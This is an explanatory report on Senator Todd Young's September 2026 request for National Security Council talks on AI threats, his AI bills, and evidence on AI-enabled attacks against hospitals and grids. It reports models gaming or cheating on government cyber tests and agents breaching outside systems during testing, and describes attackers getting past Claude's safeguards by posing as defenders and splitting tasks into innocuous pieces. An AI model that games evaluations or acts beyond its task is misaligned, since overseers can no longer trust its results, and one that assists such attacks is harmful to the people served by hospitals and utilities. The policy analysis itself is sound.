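# Senator Todd Young's September 2026 request for White House talks on AI security threats

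## The letter of September 24, 2026

On September 24, 2026, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Marco Rubio about the threat that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to national security. He asked for recurring discussions between the National Security Council (NSC), AI developers and cybersecurity experts, and warned that attackers could use AI to target hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure. The NSC is the White House body that advises the president on security and coordinates the departments involved. Rubio directs its work as National Security Advisor and is also Secretary of State.

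Two committee posts gave Young some standing on the matter. He sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, an announcement from Senator Mark Kelly's office of a bill the two senators wrote together. He also chairs the Commerce subcommittee on surface transportation, freight, pipelines and safety, according to his office's *Press Releases*. Pipelines are similar to the targets he had in mind. Neither post puts him in charge of AI policy, hospitals or electric power.

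Young's request was mild compared with other AI news that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a researcher publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning of existential risk, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down. AI companies also disclosed that their AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites. President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

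### The request

Young first shared the letter with the news site Semafor, where Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* that Young wanted the NSC to hold "formal discussions" with AI developers and cybersecurity specialists to help participants better understand the dangers AI poses to national security. Young's office issued a press release the same day, which Targeted News Service redistributed. In the release, the council would convene "recurring discussions" with participants including federal officials, leading AI developers and cybersecurity experts.

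The request for "formal" and "recurring" talks differs modestly but meaningfully from existing practice. Federal officials already talked to AI companies in 2026, sometimes with large effects, but they tended to do so when a particular model worried them. A formal series would presumably have an agenda and a fixed set of participants, and it would continue between crises.

The subject is broad, described as "emerging AI threats" in the title of the release and as national security threats in Gold's account. Neither summary mentions an interval between meetings, a written product or a deadline. These details matter because anyone can check whether a requested report arrived on time, while a series of private conversations is much harder to check from outside, since an observer might learn only that the meetings took place.

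Four months earlier, Young's fellow Indiana Republican, Senator Jim Banks, had asked for something easier to verify. In a letter his office published as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days. Banks wanted the information to come to him, whereas the talks Young proposed would, on Gold's account, improve understanding among the participants, and Congress would benefit only if someone then told it what they had learned.

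### The warning

Gold reported the warning that AI-enabled attacks "could potentially target hospitals, electric grids, and other infrastructure".

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person directs it. One well-known case predated Young's letter. Friedman (2025), in *Senators urge NCD Cairncross to lead in coordinating government response*, reported on a letter in which Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst cited Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had directed its AI system to carry out a campaign autonomously against 30 entities in September 2025. An agent that broke into a hospital's network while pursuing some other task, without anyone telling it to, would also fall under the definition.

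Hospitals, electric grids, water supply and banking are all critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. AI is a particular problem for them mostly because it speeds up attacks. Attackers get into computers through vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that operators usually fix by installing a corrected version, called a patch. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) wrote in a separate letter on November 17 that AI can find these flaws and help attackers exploit them faster than many organizations can respond. Testing and installing a patch across interconnected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. A hospital, for example, cannot easily switch off the systems its wards depend on while technicians test a fix. Attacks get faster as models improve, while much of the defensive work still follows maintenance schedules.

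The most capable systems are therefore the main worry. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Young's earlier bill with Kelly, which would direct the National Security Agency to write security guidance for AI, covers systems with "critical capabilities" that "match or exceed human expert performance" in chemical and other sensitive fields, as PYMNTS, a business news site, reported. Because that test compares a model with human experts rather than with other models, a model that passes will still pass after better ones are released.

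Young had reason to want these people to meet, because each group knows things the others don't. Developers can find out what a new model can do before anyone outside the company has used it. Security specialists see how attackers get into networks, and federal officials have intelligence about which foreign governments are trying to do so. It is unclear whether they would share this information candidly in front of competitors and the government.

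### Rubio's two posts and the NSC's powers

Gold wrote that Young had addressed the letter to the Secretary of State, while Young's office said he had written to the National Security Advisor. Both titles refer to Rubio, who has held the two posts since May 2025. Henry Kissinger, in the 1970s, was the only person before him to hold both at once.

The title in the press release fits the request better, because the National Security Advisor, not the State Department, runs the NSC. Gold probably chose the title that readers know. Other senators had also written to Rubio as Secretary. Banks did so in May, in a letter that also went to the heads of Treasury and Commerce. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, dated August 3, also addressed him as Secretary and used the State Department's street address. It asked, among other things, what role the NSC and other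 offices played in decisions about AI models. Some senators therefore did not know, seven weeks before Young's letter, how far the council was already involved.

Senators can also less easily question Rubio as National Security Advisor, the role Young's request concerns, than as Secretary of State. The Senate confirms the Secretary of State, who then testifies before its committees. The president appoints the National Security Advisor without a vote, and by long custom advisors decline to testify about their work.

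Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, traced it to a wider rethinking of how the government made decisions after the Second World War. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's National Security Advisor, a post formally called Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs (APNSA). As that title suggests, the role is mainly to assist the president. The council's members are the president, the vice president and several cabinet secretaries. A White House staff does the daily work of calling departments together, collecting their assessments, trying to settle disputes between them and drafting directives for the president to sign.

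Decisions from this process bind federal departments because the president has signed them. In June 2026, for example, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden-era directive centered on civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The NSC staff cannot bind departments on their own authority, and they have hardly any authority over private companies. They cannot fine an AI developer, license a model or make a hospital install a patch. Companies can legally decline a White House invitation, though it is hard to do so.

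Agencies outside the NSC have legal power over Young's two examples. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Department of Health and Human Services enforces rules on how hospitals protect electronic patient records. The NSC's job is to coordinate agencies, and it could include both in the talks. Power companies and hospitals would have to act on the findings only if one of those agencies, the president or Congress required it.

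Young could not compel the NSC to act. Subpoenas come from committees, not individual senators. The Justice Department advised in 2017 that individual members of Congress have no authority to oversee the executive branch unless their chamber or a committee has delegated it to them, so officials may treat their letters as requests. Rubio could agree, pass the letter to an aide or leave it unanswered.

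A senator does have indirect means, such as giving the letter to a reporter, as Young did, raising the matter at a hearing or delaying the president's nominees. He can also try to write the request into law. *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026) listed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, among the things the Senate had to pass after its return in November. A provision in such a bill could require the talks, set how often they take place and require a report, none of which the letter could do by itself.

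### Three meanings of oversight

The phrase "more AI oversight" comes from Semafor's headline. Young's office titled its release *Young Calls for National Security Council Discussions on Emerging AI Threats*. The wording matters because people in Washington were using "oversight" in 2026 for at least three activities, which require very different things of an AI company.

In the weakest sense, oversight means that the government learns about AI. Officials meet developers, ask questions and hear what the models can do, but the company decides what to disclose, and no action automatically follows from what it says. Banks's office used the word about as loosely in May, when it announced a letter requesting a briefing as a call for "strong AI oversight".

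Government testing of models goes further. A developer gives officials access to a model, often before release, and they test whether it can, for example, discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Officials then depend less on the company's account because they have their own measurements. Banks was using "testing" in roughly this sense by June. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) describes a letter in which he urged agencies to consider, in any voluntary federal testing, the risk that AI might come to improve itself without human intervention. He was responding to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2 to set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.

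Binding rules remove that choice, and the clearest example from the summer is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Companies that failed to comply would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and unions criticized a provision that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

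Republican senators disagreed about whether such rules were necessary. On September 29 Trump and leading AI executives signed a safety accord that Trump called "morally binding", and Nichols collected reactions the next day. John Hoeven of North Dakota wanted "the strength of statute and law and regulation". Rick Scott of Florida said it was ultimately up to the companies to do the right thing. The majority leader, John Thune, welcomed the accord but said he would work to put some safety protections into law.

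Young's letter asked for talks that Gold said were meant to improve understanding, and neither she nor Young's office mentioned testing models or imposing new duties on companies. Two other appeals that became public the same day went further. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported that nearly half the states had demanded regulation. In the House, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) wrote to Trump as he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Its members wanted the two countries to coordinate on testing and incident reporting, and wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American critical infrastructure. Semafor's headline overstated Young's request, since oversight ordinarily means that the overseer can check a company's claims or require it to change course.

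Still, talks with the White House can change what a company does even when no rule requires it to. On June 26, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6, then its newest model, after discussions with the administration. A letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published on August 4 acknowledged that officials may have been responding to real security concerns, but warned that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" standards and decisions cause harm. It also insisted that the executive branch keep Congress informed when it uses powers that Congress has delegated. Regular meetings might make such interventions less ad hoc, but would do little to make them less opaque unless someone published an account of the meetings.

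## Young's work on AI before the letter, 2020 to 2026

Young had been proposing AI policy for six years when he wrote to Rubio. Nearly all his proposals required federal agencies to consult experts, collect data or write guidance, and made participation voluntary for AI companies.

His posts suited this work. Besides the Intelligence Committee, he sits on the full Senate Commerce Committee, which considers bills on AI standards. *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), the record of a September 2025 hearing, lists him as a member. He also chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which probably explains a smaller bill he introduced in March 2026 with Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set standards for biological data used in AI, according to his office's announcement,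 *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American Leadership in AI and Biotech* (2026).

### The advisory panel, the forums and the roadmap

Young's first AI law came from the FUTURE of AI Act, which he introduced in 2020 with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. The law created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts who make recommendations to the government, according to his office in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

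In 2023 Young joined Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Schneider notes in *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)* that Young and Schumer had already drafted the CHIPS and Science Act together. The group started with three educational briefings for senators, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. That fall the four senators moderated nine "AI Insight Forums", where more than 150 experts spoke. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark attended the first, on September 13, along with union and civil rights leaders. Later forums covered jobs, elections, privacy and the risks of AI.

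The ninth forum was about national security, and most of its guests came from the defense world. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists executives from Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen Hamilton, retired officers, two civil liberties lawyers and one Microsoft vice president. None of the guests listed worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The office said one aim was to use AI to strengthen the military, whereas the talks Young wanted in 2026 were about how attackers could use it.

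The forums are a good model for what he later asked of the NSC, and they had two advantages over White House talks. Senators attended, so Congress heard from the experts directly. The group also published the participants' names, links to their written statements and a report of its conclusions.

Young did not expect the forums to lead to a big law. He told Roll Call in October 2023 that "existing laws and regulations will help us address most of the risks" (*You want your senators to read books*). In the podcast interview *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill*, Overly describes Young as looking outside Congress for answers to worries about bias, national security and even "doomsday scenarios".

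The group's roadmap of May 2024 went somewhat further than that. Its most prominent figure was proposed spending of at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research and development. The four senators also asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, and to work out what circumstances "would warrant a requirement" to evaluate a model before release. They supported standards for the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Young therefore put his name to the idea that mandatory testing might someday be justified, but the roadmap was not binding and left the committees to decide when.

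Two other suggestions in the roadmap anticipate the 2026 letter. One was to explore creating a center where AI companies and the federal government could share information to help monitor AI risks. The other was for the executive branch to update Congress regularly on its AI work, which would have let senators follow talks like the NSC's.

Some of this soon became legislation. On July 31, 2024, the Commerce Committee approved Young's first Future of AI Innovation Act and the CREATE AI Act (Axios, *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills*, 2024). Young praised the bills for striking "the right balance on targeted voluntary standards" (Giant FM, *Sen. Young Praises Commerce Committee Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bills*). Cantwell said the first bill "does not include any new requirement on companies" (video on Dailymotion). Neither bill became law before that Congress ended, and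 Young reintroduced both in 2026.

### State laws and Chinese models in 2025

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill (Commerce Committee Democrats, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who wanted to keep it, so Young voted to strike it. His vote is weak evidence of his views on overriding state laws, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to strike it. Young did not mention state laws when he announced his main AI bills in 2026, and his view of newer proposals, such as the three-year override in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, is unclear.

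A month after the vote, he and six other Republican senators signed a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek's R1 model is open, so anyone can download and modify it. In the letter, which Young's office (2025) published, the senators compared the danger to that of Huawei equipment, which Congress had paid to remove from American telephone networks. They asked Lutnick to look for back doors and other vulnerabilities in Chinese open models, find out whether American data was reaching China's military, explain how his department would investigate possible harm to American users, and report any illicit use of American chips or models.

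The senators also wanted Congress briefed on the answers "as soon as practical". The 2025 letter demanded more than the one to Rubio because it included this request and specific questions for Lutnick. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the defense policy act of December 2025 then barred DeepSeek's models from the Defense Department and its app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

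### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

Young's closest precedent for the 2026 letter is a bill about the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying and code-making agency, which is separate from the NSC. He and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* on November 19, 2025. Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties had introduced a House version, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, that June.

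The bill would require the NSA's AI Security Center to write voluntary guidance for developers on protecting the most advanced AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign governments and other well-funded attackers. Much of the guidance would be about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. It would also cover staff vetting, control of network access and counterintelligence.

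The bill would require the NSA's director, while writing the guidance, to engage with prominent AI developers and researchers "to assess and anticipate the capabilities" of systems that matter for national security. The agency would do this by reviewing companies' published safety and security policies, interviewing experts, hosting roundtables and expert panels, and visiting the places where developers build AI. These conversations are much like the ones Young later wanted the NSC to hold, except that the bill ties them to written guidance and includes site visits. The duty falls only on the agency, and a company that declined an interview or a visit would face no penalty.

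The NSA would have to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report within 180 days of enactment and a final report, with a public version, within 365 days. Young, a member of the Senate committee, would have received both.

However, the bill is meant to keep attackers away from AI, while the letter was about attackers who already have it. The two overlap when someone steals a model, because the bill covers systems that match human experts at "cyber offense", and a thief could use such a model to attack a hospital. But guidance against theft would do little to stop a criminal who pays for an ordinary subscription or downloads an open model, or an AI agent that breaks into an outside network during a test.

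WTFVote's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in an online bill tracker, shows no action on the bill after its referral to the Intelligence Committee. Yet much of the bill's substance became law within a month. Section 6601 of the defense act of December 18, 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), orders the NSA to develop and publish security guidance to defend AI from theft by hostile states. The two texts are similar enough to suggest a common origin, though Kraus does not credit the Young and Kelly bill in his analysis of the section.

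Congress gave the NSA the task of writing guidance but made consulting companies optional. In the enacted version, the agency's director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies, where Young's bill said "shall". The enacted version also drops the bill's requirement for reports to the intelligence committees. The letter to Rubio could be read as a second attempt at the consultation, this time through the White House and on a wider subject.

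The NSA published guidance on AI supply chain risks in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). The guidance covers tampered training data and weaknesses in models, software and hardware. CADE does not say whether section 6601 prompted the guidance.

### Putting CAISI into law

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. The Commerce Department set it up without a law specifically authorizing it, so a commerce secretary can reshape or close it. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in 2025.

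Young's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would establish CAISI in statute, so that only another act of Congress could abolish it. He introduced the bill on February 26, 2026, as S. 3952, with Cantwell, the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper. It would require NIST to set up the office within 90 days. CAISI would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, and would produce a toolkit for responding to cybersecurity incidents that involve AI.

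CAISI would have to do this work with information that is public or that companies volunteer. The bill expressly gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority, so a developer could withhold a model from CAISI without breaking this law.

Any confidential material that companies shared would be exempt from public records requests. Only CAISI and the company that shared it could have access to it, although NIST's director could release combined findings that do not identify anyone. These protections should make developers more willing to cooperate. But on a plain reading, they would also stop CAISI from giving the NSC a developer's confidential results on, say, a model's hacking ability. White House talks that included the developer would be one way around that.

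Under the bill, CAISI would bring federal agencies and companies together twice a year to exchange methods for evaluating AI and to speed up national standards. NIST would consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least every quarter. These meetings would be technical, very different from the NSC's work on intelligence and crisis planning, but Young was already proposing regular meetings seven months before the letter.

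The Senate had done little with the bill by the time Young wrote his letter. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), another tracker entry, still listed it as "Introduced" in early September. The Commerce Committee met on August 5 to vote on legislation, but none of the five bills on its agenda, *Executive Session 24* (2026), was Young's, and most were about children's online safety.

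The House moved faster, and in June its Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, presented the bill as a way to support the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and said that the office perhaps needed more money than members were proposing (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

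### Research computing and labor data

Young's other two main bills of 2026 have less to do with security. On April 29 he reintroduced the CREATE AI Act with Heinrich, Rounds and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, reuniting three of the four working group members. The bill would establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data, software and computing tools, so that university researchers could do work that only large companies can now afford. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argued in the release from Young's office, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), that it would help independent scientists evaluate models and study how to keep control of them. The House Science Committee approved the House version on June 25, according to Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence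 Bills* (2026).

Young then introduced the AI DATA Act on June 10 with Kelly and his Indiana colleague Jim Banks. It would have the Census Bureau ask businesses every quarter for ten years how they use AI and how it affects their workers. Young's office explained in *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact* (2026) that the Labor and Commerce Departments would publish a yearly report on AI and jobs over the same period. No further action on the bill has been reported.

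### What Young asked of AI companies

All four bills would bind federal agencies, in some cases with strict deadlines, but none would require AI developers to submit models for testing, report incidents or meet security standards. The roadmap is the main exception in his record, because it at least raised the question of when such duties might be necessary. His vote on the moratorium also left states free to impose their own rules, whatever his reasons.

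In his 2026 statements on these bills, Young neither endorsed nor rejected mandatory rules for AI companies. In February he said he wanted AI to reflect American values and support American innovation. In April he said the country "must harness AI's potential and mitigate its risks", and offered the research resource as a way to do both. In May he told the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, that AI was one of the defining geopolitical contests of the century and cited his own bills as part of the answer, according to his office's *Young at Ripon Society* (2026).

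In mid-September, Senate negotiators were debating whether to make AI companies demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Young's letter ten days later was much closer to his earlier work than to that debate, because he was still asking officials to consult companies that were free to decline. But his concern had widened from protecting American AI to protecting the country from attacks that use it, and he had gone to the White House instead of an agency.

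## AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids: the evidence by September 2026

When Young wrote his letter, there was still no widely cited case of an AI-enabled attack that had shut down a US hospital or part of the US grid. Hackers had badly disrupted American health care and cut off electricity in Ukraine, but they did so before AI could do much of the work for them. Other hackers had since used AI to break into companies and government agencies, mostly to steal data. The case for taking Young's warning seriously was that AI was quickly getting better at hacking, while hospitals and utilities were slow to repair their systems.

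### How AI speeds up an attack

Attacks on large organizations tend to follow the same course. The attackers survey the target's computers from outside, find a weak point and get in. They then collect passwords that let them move from machine to machine until they reach something worth stealing or breaking. This can take skilled people days or weeks. An AI agent can survey many targets at once, search unfamiliar software for vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, and sort stolen files by value.

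Anthropic's investigators think AI makes more difference across the whole attack than in writing exploits, which gets most of the attention, because attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a break-in where criminals went from one developer's stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

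Hospitals and utilities have to protect both their office computers, which handle email, billing and records, and their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as the switches in a power grid. An attack on office computers alone may force a hospital to turn patients away because it can't open its records. To cut off power, attackers usually have to get from the office network into the control systems, which utilities try to keep separate, and then know how to work the equipment.

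Security flaws in hospital and power grid equipment are slow to fix. A hospital scanner or a substation controller may stay in service for well over a decade, sometimes after its maker has stopped supplying patches, and a hospital usually can't change the software in a medical device without the manufacturer. Much of this equipment runs day and night. Security teams for critical infrastructure have also long been short of resources, according to OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter signed by many other technology companies.

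Mandiant, Google's security business, estimated that attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting a newly patched flaw in 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. As a rough comparison, the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid give a utility up to 35 days to review a new patch for its more important systems, then another 35 days to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. If a supplier released a patch on March 1, attackers might be using the flaw by March 6, while a utility that had not yet installed the patch could still be within the rules on May 10.

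Federal rules set no deadline for hospitals to patch critical flaws when the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a 15-day limit in January 2025. That limit would still have been ten days longer than attackers needed, on average, to exploit them.

The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. Attackers never exploit most flaws, and the five-day average covers only the flaws they did exploit. Attackers may also be unable to reach a flaw in a control system if the utility keeps that system off the internet. On the other hand, the average predates the models that worried officials in 2026.

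### Attacks without AI: Change Healthcare and Ukraine

The most damaging attack on American health care so far predates capable AI agents. On February 21, 2024, criminals locked the systems of Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company that processes insurance claims and payments for much of American medicine. Pharmacies could not check patients' coverage, and hospitals could not bill insurers. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. The attackers exposed the data of about 190 million people, more than half the US population, according to the health department's records.

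UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that lacked a second identity check. They then spent nine days inside before locking the systems, and the company paid a ransom of $22 million. AI would have done little to help them get in, but it might have shortened those nine days, giving defenders less time to notice them. The attack also hurt hospitals whose own networks were sound, because they depended on the same supplier.

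The best-known attacks on power systems took place in Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distribution companies, according to the US Department of Homeland Security, which helped investigate. The attackers had infected office computers through email months earlier, then reached the control systems and opened circuit breakers remotely. Crews restored power within hours by working the equipment by hand. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour using malware that could send commands to the switches on its own.

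These attacks took months of preparation by people who understood grid equipment, and the blackouts were short. AI could plausibly reduce the preparation and expertise required. It would do less to stop crews from driving to a substation and closing breakers by hand to restore power, although a utility that has automated more of its network may have fewer such crews.

### AI in real attacks, 2025 and 2026

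The Chinese spying campaign that Senators Hassan and Ernst cited in 2025 is the best-documented early case of AI carrying out most of an attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a handful of them.

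The attackers told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, mostly with security tools that anyone can download.

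Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, reported their complaint that Anthropic had not released the technical details outsiders would need to verify it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covers similar doubts about the 80 to 90 percent figure, including those of Dan Tentler, a security company co-founder. The figure measures AI's share of the tactical work, and the people who chose the targets and decided what to steal may have mattered more than their 10 to 20 percent share implies.

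Evidence from a second company, Google, also supports the general trend. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee on June 4 that criminals had used AI to help find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google helped the maker fix the flaw first. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen, though Joyce expected that other such exploits were already in use. She said hackers didn't need the newest models because they could get similar results by building specialized software around weaker ones.

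Anthropic published its most detailed account of misuse on September 10, two weeks before Young's letter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). By then Anthropic had seen criminals, state spies and a lone political activist working in much the same way as the Chinese group. One Russian-speaking spy's AI agents rebuilt his malware whenever security software detected it. Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into one software supplier and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attack on Change Healthcare had already shown how much harm a breach of a shared supplier can do.

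A few of these cases came close to Young's examples. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates targeted about fifty organizations, some in energy and health care. The successful break-ins that Anthropic described were at an education company and a retailer, and the group also took citizens' records from a government agency. In another case, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Enough chargers switching on and off together could strain a local grid, but extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

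In every cyber operation in the September account, the hackers used versions of Claude weaker than Mythos, the Anthropic model that raised the most concern about hacking. Actual attacks were therefore some way behind what the best models could do in tests.

Neither Joyce in testimony nor the companies in their open letter named an American hospital or power grid that an AI-enabled attack had disrupted, although that would have been the obvious example to cite. This is good evidence that no major case was public, at least up to late August. It doesn't rule out a smaller one, because investigators of an ordinary ransomware attack may never learn whether the criminals used AI, and hospitals have reasons to say little about how attackers got in.

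### Mythos and the tests on simulated networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from ARI, compares that figure with the single and double digits of a year before. The count was Anthropic's own, and security contractors were still checking the reports. But even if many of the flaws turned out to be minor, software makers suddenly had far more to fix, and hospitals and utilities would eventually have far more patches to install.

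Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how well they carry out longer parts of an attack. It does this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with vulnerabilities built in. Its main range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

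The second range, the seven-step Cooling Tower, is closer to Young's warning about the grid because it includes operational technology. Mythos failed it in April, but it got stuck among the office computers, so the test did not properly measure its skill with industrial controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

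The most recent success rates published before Young's letter came from a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the US office that his bill would establish in law. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, compared a new Chinese model with the best American ones. The agencies found that four publicly released closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, had by then completed the corporate range.

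| Model | Reported in 2026 | Corporate network completed | Industrial range completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | None |
| Best closed models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the differences between neighboring rows mean little. But even a low rate could be useful to an attacker. At 30 percent, someone who tried five times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

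AISI's ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Every run begins with the attacker already inside the network, and the designers ensure that a route to the end exists. AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems, but could not tell whether it could attack well-defended ones. A large utility's control room is presumably well defended, though some small hospitals may be closer to the weakly defended systems.

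AISI limited how much text a model could process in each run, and the models were still improving when they reached the limit, so their full ability is probably higher than the tests showed. But in July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a raw score may include some successes that the model achieved by cheating.

The trend is clearer than any single result. AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, rated by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the tests could barely measure their ability. Mythos solved all six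 of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

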